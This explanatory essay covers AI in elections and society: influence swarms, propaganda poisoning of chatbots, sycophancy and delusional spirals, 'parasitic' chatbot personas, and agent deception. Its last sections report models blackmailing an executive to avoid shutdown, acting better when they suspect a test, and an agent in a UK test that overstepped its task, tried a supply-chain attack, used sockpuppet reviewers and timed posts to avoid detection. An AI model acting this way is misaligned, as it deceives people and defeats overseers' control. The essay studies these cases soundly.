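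Operators who reach a large audience usually do so through someone who already has one. In Israel's 2026 election, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared a television channel's report of crowded polling stations in Arab communities, illustrated with a picture of a crowd of voters. The watchdog group FakeReporter concluded that the picture was AI-generated. The post passed 2 million views, out of just over 3 million for all the election-day falsehoods the group examined, according to Ynet's Hebrew report *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו*. The picture reached that many people through Netanyahu's audience, and a competent photo editor could have made it without AI.

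### What a swarm would add

Older botnets are networks of automated accounts that mostly post the same slogans on a fixed schedule, which is how platforms catch them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need very little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

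Suppose an operator gives a group of AI agents the goal of making a town distrust its water company, then leaves them to write all the posts. One agent has spent four months posting as a retired plumber, mostly about football and his bad knees. Another posts as a young mother. When a pipe bursts, the plumber says he warned the company years ago, and the mother asks whether anyone else's children have been ill. A real resident replies that the water tested clean. The plumber answers her politely, with a plausible detail about how the company takes its samples, and the software stores the exchange for their next conversation. The question about children draws more replies than the plumber's complaint, so the other agents start asking about children too.

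The resident now seems to be hearing from a dozen worried neighbours. People treat their peers' beliefs as evidence, which is sensible as long as the peers formed those beliefs separately. But if one system wrote all twelve opinions, the resident has learned what one operator wants her to think. She may then repeat that opinion to her sister, who knows and trusts her.

A swarm could also test thousands of versions of a message and keep the most effective ones, but it could judge them mostly by likes, replies and shares. In the petition experiments, the arguments that changed minds were not the ones that got signatures, and there is no reason to expect the posts that get the most replies to be the ones that change votes.

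People could use AI to do harm without changing anyone's mind. Schroeder and colleagues describe a swarm that sends a single journalist, official or whistleblower thousands of abusive messages, each different and apparently from a separate person. The target may leave public life before anyone establishes that the senders were fake.

In later work on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues sort AI-enabled operations into four levels. As of October 2026, they had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

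| Level | Division of labour | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted content | People run the campaign and use models to write, translate or vary messages | Well documented, as in the Iranian case |
| Coordinated personas | Many accounts keep separate identities, but people direct them | Investigators have reported cases |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Components exist, no clear case at scale |
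| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their own intermediate goals and reassign tasks | Speculative |

Another Israeli case probably involved coordinated personas. According to Ynet's *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?*, FakeReporter alleges that more than 100 profiles with AI-generated pictures posed as ordinary Israelis, praised the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and attacked its rivals and allies. The investigators became suspicious partly because the comments were so alike. A good swarm would vary its comments, so the operations that investigators catch are probably cruder than the best ones.

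The team expects operations that combine people and AI to appear before autonomous ones. A local organiser knows which grievance matters in which district, and real supporters already have followers online. AI can write fifty versions of the organiser's message for supporters to post under their own names. Much of such a campaign is ordinary politics, so it is hard to tell the two apart.

### From 2016 to the midterms

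In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian company, employed people to pose as Americans on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of the company's content, and researchers later detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Generative AI became widely available before the elections of 2023 and 2024, and commentators predicted that it would overwhelm them. Almost half the world's population could vote in those elections.

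Faked recordings and videos circulated in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that older influences mattered more, above all politicians' own willingness to lie. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, reported in May 2024 that 15% of the accounts on X praising Donald Trump and criticising Joe Biden were fake, but the counts in The Straits Times' *Fake US election-related accounts proliferating on X, study says* are 12,391 out of 94,363, which is 13%. This small discrepancy is a reason to treat such figures as rough.

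By the midterms of November 2026, American campaigns were using AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated ads and at least $187 million spent on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won even though one ad put him and his allies in ancient Greek armour inside a Trojan horse and another showed him laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11".

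Strategists thought many of the ads were too absurd to persuade anyone. They may be right, but the election result is weak evidence for it. Democrats won nationally by a landslide that many polls had predicted, and a candidate can win comfortably despite losing two points because of a lie. An election has no control group, so nobody can know how Michigan would have voted without seeing the Trojan horse.

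### Posts, views and votes

Cyabra's study of the midterms shows why the number of fake posts is a poor measure of an operation's effect. From 31 August to 19 October 2026, the company examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The posts were about six campaigns in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which cites a *New York Times* article, Cyabra classed about 19,300 of the accounts as fake or coordinated and roughly one post in nine as suspect. In Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to two candidates for governor. But real users drew 99.8% of the views on X.

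One ninth of 274,000 is about 30,000 posts. This measures volume, and it sounds alarming.

Suspect posts on X drew far fewer views than genuine ones. If eight genuine posts and one suspect post shared 1,000 views in the proportions Cyabra found, the suspect post would get two views and the genuine posts about 125 each. This example assumes that one post in nine on X was suspect, but Cyabra's figure covers all four platforms. The gap is so wide that suspect posts would still get far fewer views if the share on X were different.

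The effect on votes is a third quantity, and estimating it requires made-up numbers. Suppose posts about one race were viewed 50 million times on X. Suspect posts would account for 100,000 of those views. If each person who saw these posts saw five of them, they reached 20,000 people. Suppose half of those people could vote in that race, and one in 200 of those voters changed their vote because of the posts. The operation would have changed 50 votes. Ten times as many posts would not change 500 votes unless the views grew as well. Cyabra had no evidence that the accounts changed anyone's vote, and it did not establish who ran them.

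The 99.8% figure also has weaknesses. If a real person with a large following repeats a claim that began with a fake account, the views presumably count towards real users, even though the operation succeeded in spreading its claim. Cyabra can also count only the fakes it recognises, and it looks for signs such as simultaneous posting and repeated talking points, which a swarm would avoid. Some of the accounts it caught had people behind them, so the study does not measure AI's share of the activity either.

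### The Talarico video

One Russian operation did reach a large audience with a claim. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account less than two months old posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, their name for a Russia-linked group that stages fake whistleblower videos, often by filming real actors and using AI to swap their faces. In 2024, the group made similar false accusations against Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

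KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the post spread. Fifteen bots shared it immediately. About 12 hours later, three X accounts with large followings, all of which had spread the group's stories before, included one of the videos in their own posts. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. The video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

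AI probably made the video cheaper and more convincing. But the new account had few followers, and the large audience came through three accounts that had built up a following over time. The number of views is also not the number of people who watched, and someone who watches a video may disbelieve it. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, thinks operations like this mostly reinforce what people already believe.

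The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and so did Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. The sources that AI Overview cited did not mention the matter. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by a former director of the US government's centre on foreign influence, attributes the failure to a data void. When a claim is new, nobody has yet published a reliable rebuttal, so a system that searches the web mainly finds sources that are spreading it. She thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots or just got lucky.

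Talarico won, although nobody can say what the video did to his margin.

### Why more falsehood may not mean more believers

Before these elections, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because supply had never limited how much misinformation people read. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user read very few of them, and a small, very active minority read most. That minority had the same access to false stories as everyone else, but trusted institutions less or was more partisan. Someone who wanted to read that an election was stolen could find plenty of articles before ChatGPT existed, and more articles won't increase that person's demand for them or make uninterested people look for them.

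Attention is also limited. A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and AI does not give people more time to read. They argued that AI doesn't make it much easier to reach people either, since that depends on advertising, followers and access to platforms. Journalists can also use AI to make reliable content more appealing, and people see far more reliable content than misleading content. AI would therefore have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misleading content gained more overall.

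In their later essay, Simon and Altay add that people are hard to persuade because they distrust strangers. Repeating a claim usually makes it more believable, but not when people do not trust the source. An analysis that pooled studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries found that they were good at spotting false news and that their typical mistake was to doubt true news.

Field experiments support this pessimism about mass persuasion. In 40 experiments on American campaigns, advertising and personal contact had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and changed turnout very slightly. Researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no effect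 on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

These results are compatible with the 13-point shifts in conversations with AI. A voter who barely notices an ad, and has known both parties all her life, is much harder to persuade than a paid participant discussing housing policy. The sceptics' prediction also held up in 2024 and, as far as anyone can tell, in 2026, unlike predictions of an information apocalypse.

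Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with a competitive press. Schroeder and colleagues' paper on Africa examines Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and pressure on journalists make false claims harder to check. About 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, so an online campaign cannot reach most of them directly. But many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whom others listen to are online, and a rumour may spread from a phone to a radio programme with no sign of where it came from. AI models also write less well in many African languages, which hampers both propagandists and the software meant to catch them.

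### Private conversations

The sceptical argument is mostly about public posts and advertising. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that might pose as people, form relationships with large numbers of individuals and only then start to mislead them, but they set the idea aside as entirely speculative. That was reasonable in 2023. Since then, experiments have shown that a model can hold a persuasive conversation, and agents can now maintain a persona from one conversation to the next.

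Such an operation would avoid some of the obstacles that sceptics point to. People willingly give their attention to a friend they enjoy talking to, and distrust of strangers matters less after two months of messages. Software can also manage thousands of friendships, many more than a human operator can. Starting those friendships would still be hard, because most people do not answer unexpected messages from strangers. The campaign experiments that found an average effect of zero also included conversations with canvassers, so talking to people doesn't necessarily change their votes.

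Investigators would have trouble seeing any of this, because they find fake networks by searching public posts. CNA's experts warn that disinformation in private messaging apps is far harder to track. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence of absence here than on X. It is still some evidence, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can inspect how people use their models. However, they can't see what an operator does with a freely downloadable model on his own machine.

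### Poisoned sources

Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants the answer and probably trusts the chatbot more than an unknown social media account. Anyone who can corrupt the answer therefore does not need followers or a convincing persona.

Propagandists can get false claims into a chatbot's answers in two ways. Models learn from text collected from the web, so an operator can publish large amounts of propaganda and hope that developers include it in the training data. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and have few human visitors, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that it was built mainly for the programs that gather text for AI models. An operator can also publish pages for chatbots to find when they search the web while answering. The Talarico error almost certainly came from a web search, since it appeared within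 a day and training a model takes much longer. An error from live search can disappear as soon as better sources exist, while one learned in training may last until the developer trains the model again.

CASM Technology, a lab that studies the integrity of information, found that Russian operators had deliberately targeted chatbots. Drozdiak reports that the chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. That proportion depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked, and an ordinary user would not encounter propaganda that often.

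Chatbots did better in other tests. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which about 92 to 95% of chatbots' answers on when, where and how to vote were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice found that chatbots consistently pushed back against familiar election conspiracies, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made. As in the conspiracy experiments, models have less information for rebutting a new claim than an old one, so the obvious choice for a propagandist is to spread a new lie in the last days of a campaign.

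Estimates of how many voters such a lie would reach depend on what counts as using AI. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Bode and Groome, only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But search engines also show AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them. In a survey of voters by a foundation for political consultants, reported by The Standard (2026), about two in five had received election details that way, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Allies of both parties now study which sources chatbots cite about their candidates.

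This is the most serious gap in the sceptical case, since it does not require people to want falsehoods or to trust strangers. A few companies could narrow it, for instance by having their products warn users when the only sources for a claim are new or obscure.

### Distrust as the goal

An operator may only want people to stop believing the election commission, whatever they believe instead. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the Russian operation of 2016 also aimed to spread doubt and distrust, so it may have succeeded even though it failed to change opinions or turnout. Some operators may even welcome exposure, because once people know that many accounts are fake, they can dismiss a real witness as a bot, and a politician can call a genuine recording a deepfake. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians denied genuine recordings before generative AI, and that whether the denial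 works depends mainly on whether people already trust the politician. The tactic is old, but a denial may sound more plausible once everyone has seen a good fake.

If people's usual mistake is to doubt true news, as the sceptics' own evidence suggests, they are poorly protected against a campaign to make them doubt everything, even though they are fairly well protected against a false story.

After the midterms, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, including 58% of Democrats, whose party had just won. Researchers had found no evidence of such an effect. People can worry about deepfakes without distrusting the result, and news reports about AI may have caused much of the worry. Simon, Altay and Mercier warned in 2023 that exaggerated alarm could itself reduce trust in accurate news. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University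 in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow erosion of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. If so, the quiet midterms are not evidence for or against his claim. Testing it would require surveys that follow the same people's trust over years and can separate the effect of AI from that of politicians who call elections rigged.

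## Dependence and delusion that nobody intended

The operators of the influence campaigns all wanted to mislead somebody, but a chatbot can also harm people when its maker only wants a popular product and its user only wants help or company. Much of the concern is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces it to models learning to suit the quirks of the people who rate their answers, which is easier than learning to give better answers.

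### How approval becomes agreement

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to a score for each answer. If part of that score comes from users' thumbs-up ratings, answers that please people score higher. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model learns to tell them so, even if no programmer asks for flattery.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong,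 and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it. But user approval was a poor check for sycophancy, because people can like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

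A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a false belief by agreeing with it. Suppose a man thinks there is a one in ten chance that he has found an error in the theory of relativity. He asks a chatbot, which agrees with him. If he assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a correct idea as with a wrong one, he should triple his odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a chance of one in four. A second agreement raises the chance to one in two, and a fourth to nine in ten. His arithmetic is correct, but a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed whether he was right or wrong, so he should still put the chance at one in ten.

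*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines this process with a mathematical model. Its imaginary users revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, yet they can still spiral into confidence in false beliefs. Forcing the chatbot to be factual made this rarer but did not eliminate it, probably because a chatbot can still choose facts that suit the user. The model does not measure how often this happens to real people.

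A chatbot's memory can carry the man's theory from one conversation into the next. If each chat started without any record of it, he might get a less enthusiastic answer. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. If the man also sees less of his friends, he hears less from the people most likely to tell him that he is wrong.

### Inside the conversations

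Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that does not change when evidence contradicts it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that technology has long featured in delusions. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed, but the machine never replied to them as a chatbot does.

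The team obtained chat logs from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used another model to look for 28 kinds of content and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. The model's labels matched the human majority 78% of the time, so its counts are rough.

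The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

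Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

The chatbots handled emergencies inconsistently. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases, although the paper gives 17% in one passage. One user came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

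Moore and colleagues chose these people because they had been harmed, so we can't tell from their logs how common such harm is. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots may flatter those users just as much without making them delusional.

Clinical evidence is still thin. Olsen and colleagues reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, according to Moore and colleagues. The Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by AI, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the time *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* appeared in February 2026. The paper also mentions at least 14 deaths that people have linked to serious cases. Such links are a reason to investigate the deaths, but they do not establish what caused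 them.

Newer models seem to do better. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants assessed how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded in delusional conversations. One noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while another noted that GPT-5 calmed the user down and avoided such claims. But GPT-5 often began its corrections with a short remark that seemed to endorse the user's conspiracy theory. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages in the logs of the 19 users, but they had too few conversations with it for a fair comparison.

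### Companionship, for better and worse

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika, whose maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025. People also use general assistants this way. In surveys cited by Moore and colleagues, 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship. Estimates for American teenagers range from 13% who use AI for emotional support to 52% who regularly use it for companionship, so the figure depends heavily on how the question is worded.

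For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for a month. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which includes feeling distressed when separated from the chatbot.

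On average, participants became very slightly less lonely, but they also spent less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial loneliness and dependence. But the researchers did not control how long people talked, and someone having a bad month might have turned to the chatbot more often.

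At typical levels of use, people who talked to the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, even though a warmer chatbot might be expected to create more dependence. People given personal topics were also less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These differences shrank or disappeared with heavier use. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours every night.

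There is also good evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which a generative AI therapy chatbot reduced symptoms more than being on a waiting list did. This does not show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist, but many people have no therapist and would otherwise get no help. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the text version of ChatGPT reminded users of the value of human relationships in about 23% of its messages, which suggests it was not built to isolate people. A chatbot also talked people out of false beliefs in the conspiracy experiments.

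### From a small percentage to half a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) roughly estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. 0.07% of that is 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people for each of the other two groups, but the three numbers can't be added because the groups overlap. If the rate stayed the same, every further 100 million weekly users would add 70,000 people to the first group.

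OpenAI warns that its system flags some people by mistake, which matters a lot when a condition is rare. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users had these symptoms, and the system caught 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, that would add about 240,000 people. The total would again be 560,000, but more than two in five of them would not have the symptoms. These error rates are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its own.

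Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and in any group of 800 million people, some will have them in any given week. People who are already unwell may also be more likely to talk to a chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use it, and find out whether the symptoms began before or after the conversations.

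The figures don't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because a chatbot could make an existing illness worse without causing it. OpenAI says its October update to GPT-5 reduced inadequate responses in these areas by 65 to 80%. It judged the responses by its own standards, and the clinicians it hired disagreed with each other about the right response in roughly a quarter of cases.

### The spiral communities

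Most of the delusions in the 19 logs were personal, but in 2025 many ChatGPT users began posting material online that closely resembled what other users were posting. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described what she found in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025).

In a typical case, someone with an ordinary Reddit account became absorbed in ChatGPT in April 2025 and later reported that the chatbot had "awakened" around that time. From about May, the user posted the chatbot's long manifestos about consciousness, recursion and spirals, often decorated with alchemical symbols. The two signed their posts as a "dyad". Over the following weeks, the user's earlier interests disappeared from the account and the chatbot wrote more and more of the posts. Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025,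 and nearly all the cases she could trace began with GPT-4o.

Users also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar character in another user's chatbot, and "spores", which are files that describe a particular character so that a user can restore it later. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half of them worked. Some users pasted messages back and forth so that their chatbots could talk to each other, and one joked that they had become "copy and paste bots". According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of the cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds or spores.

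Lopez's explanations are less certain than these observations. She called most of the characters parasitic because they reinforced their users' false beliefs and used those users to spread, though she thought that probably nobody, including the AI, had planned this. She suspected that an OpenAI update on 27 March was responsible, because the cases multiplied soon after it and before the sycophantic update in late April. She also thought the themes had mostly arisen independently, because some users were upset to find other people posting ideas they had considered their own discoveries. But these users were talking to the same model, and seeds were already circulating, so either could explain the similarity.

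A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the comparison with parasites ignored what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is trapped in a chatbot has an understandable reason to publish its appeals, and calling this an infection explains no more than calling Christianity a text that uses people to copy itself. Lopez replied that a parasite can make its host feel happy and generous, and that the chatbots had also drawn people in by inflating their sense of importance. The commenter still seems right to me about why people joined in.

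The spiral communities are the closest known case of a belief that an AI generated and people then spread. Harari had imagined an AI as the hidden author of a movement like QAnon. In the spiral communities, chatbots wrote much of the doctrine, people published it, and readers fed it to their own chatbots, which produced more. Unlike QAnon's followers, these users knew who the author was, which was part of the attraction. At every step, the belief could spread only because people chose to post it.

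Some users hoped their manifestos would enter the training data of later models, so that those models would need less human help to revive the belief. This hope has some basis. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and chatbots then told people who asked for medical information that it was real. There is no comparable evidence that the manifestos have changed a later model.

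*Persona Parasitology* (2026) argues that the idea is what spreads, and that each chatbot character is only a symptom of it. On this view, a friendly and sincere character could still be part of a harmful pattern. The essay predicted that distinct strains would develop, each suited to a different way of spreading, and said it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

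Later reports suggest a decline. In the discussion under *Persona Parasitology*, someone who had rechecked the originally tracked cases in December found only about half still active, and the moderator of a forum on AI risk thought such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Several commenters linked the decline to the retirement of GPT-4o. These are informal impressions, but they fit a fault in one model better than an idea that could thrive in any model.

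### What would turn private harm into social damage

The delusions in the 19 logs led people in different directions. One user tried to found a church, while others worked on physics or fell in love with a chatbot. Such delusions can be disastrous for a person and their family, but they do not give a society a common false belief or turn its citizens against the same institution. Chatbots would have to push many people the same way to do that. One model can serve hundreds of millions of users, so a small bias in its answers could have this effect even if the users never had contact with each other.

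The effect would also have to reach far more than the small share of users who now show signs of serious trouble, or reach people whose decisions affect everyone. A minister who tests every idea on a flattering chatbot could do more damage than thousands of private citizens who come to believe in faster-than-light travel. The evidence so far includes no such case.

The harm would also have to last. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days because the flattery was obvious. Milder flattery that users enjoy might persist for years, especially if people came to rely on chatbots for most of their advice. Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Users campaigned for its return, and the company brought it back within days.

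## AI agents that deceived people without being told to

An update made GPT-4o flatter its users because flattery had received high scores in training. An agent can learn to deceive people in much the same way. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and unless someone also checks how an agent finished, it gets the same reward whether or not it lied.

Suppose a company trains an agent to recover refunds from airlines and scores it by how much money it recovers. In one of thousands of practice runs, the agent invents a sick child, and the airline pays. Training then makes similar messages more likely. Nobody told the agent to lie, and it has no malice toward the airline. An agent might also lie without having practised lying. If training has taught it to keep trying methods until one works, it may try deception after honest methods fail. It could also pressure people or pay them to help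 for the same reason.

Deception is one part of the loss-of-control argument, and it needs fewer assumptions than the rest. Even if LeCun is right that nobody has a reason to build a drive for power or survival into a machine, an agent whose only goal is to get a refund could still invent a child to get it.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known experiment, a model handled email for a fictional company and had the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was moving away from this goal, that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to protect itself or to use the secret.

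Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared, so the models weren't just reacting to compromising information. Explicit instructions against this kind of behaviour made blackmail rarer but did not end it.

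We can't infer much from these rates about how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone, because the researchers wrote every email, placed the secret next to the threat, and removed most of the less harmful options. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

The models may also have suspected a test. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This could mean that tests understate the problem, because a model behaves better when it recognises a test. But a model's stated beliefs are not a reliable guide to why it acts, and the executive was fictional in every run.

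### The fake reviewers

A year later, from 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive several real members of the public. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. They ran seven models on these ranges, 122 times in all, and asked each agent to break into the network and find a hidden piece of data. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

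In the worst episode, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project's software that contained malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack, because the harm would reach its victims through software they already trust. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline of the episode from AISI's technical paper.

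Outsiders can propose a change to such a project, but one of its maintainers has to accept it. To get approval, the agent researched the maintainers, emailed two of them under invented names and sent files. One message to a Danish-speaking maintainer ended in Danish, according to a reader's comment on the case. The agent also opened a second GitHub account and posed as another programmer who supported the change.

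A member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, and somebody warned on the project's page that it was malware. The agent denied this from one account, then used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, it delayed the second account's comment by a few minutes so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and considered starting again under another name. The attempt lasted about a day and a half, and the maintainer refused the change.

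The residents in the water-company example faced the same trick, but an operator had set up those personas. Here the agent thought of them itself and had to fool only one or two people. It still failed, and a reader of the technical paper noted that Mythos 5 never found the hidden data in any run where it behaved this way. That is mildly reassuring about its powers of persuasion. AISI is less reassured because in several cases the agent narrowly failed, and the outcome depended on a person being alert.

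AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run. The five other models took none in 44 runs between them. The one-in-five rate is a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

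AISI discovered all this on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI ended every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked, which AISI counts as one of its mistakes. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

### How much the test invited it

AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. The exercise was hard, and in some runs staff had attached the wrong instructions. The agent then wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond its task, which gave it a strong incentive to do so. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

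OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover what they could do on the open internet. The agents were also told to try other methods rather than give up if their first approach failed. A conscientious employee would not take this as permission to deceive strangers, and AISI had thought it unnecessary to tell models trained in good behaviour that it wasn't. Anthropic responded that the field needs a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

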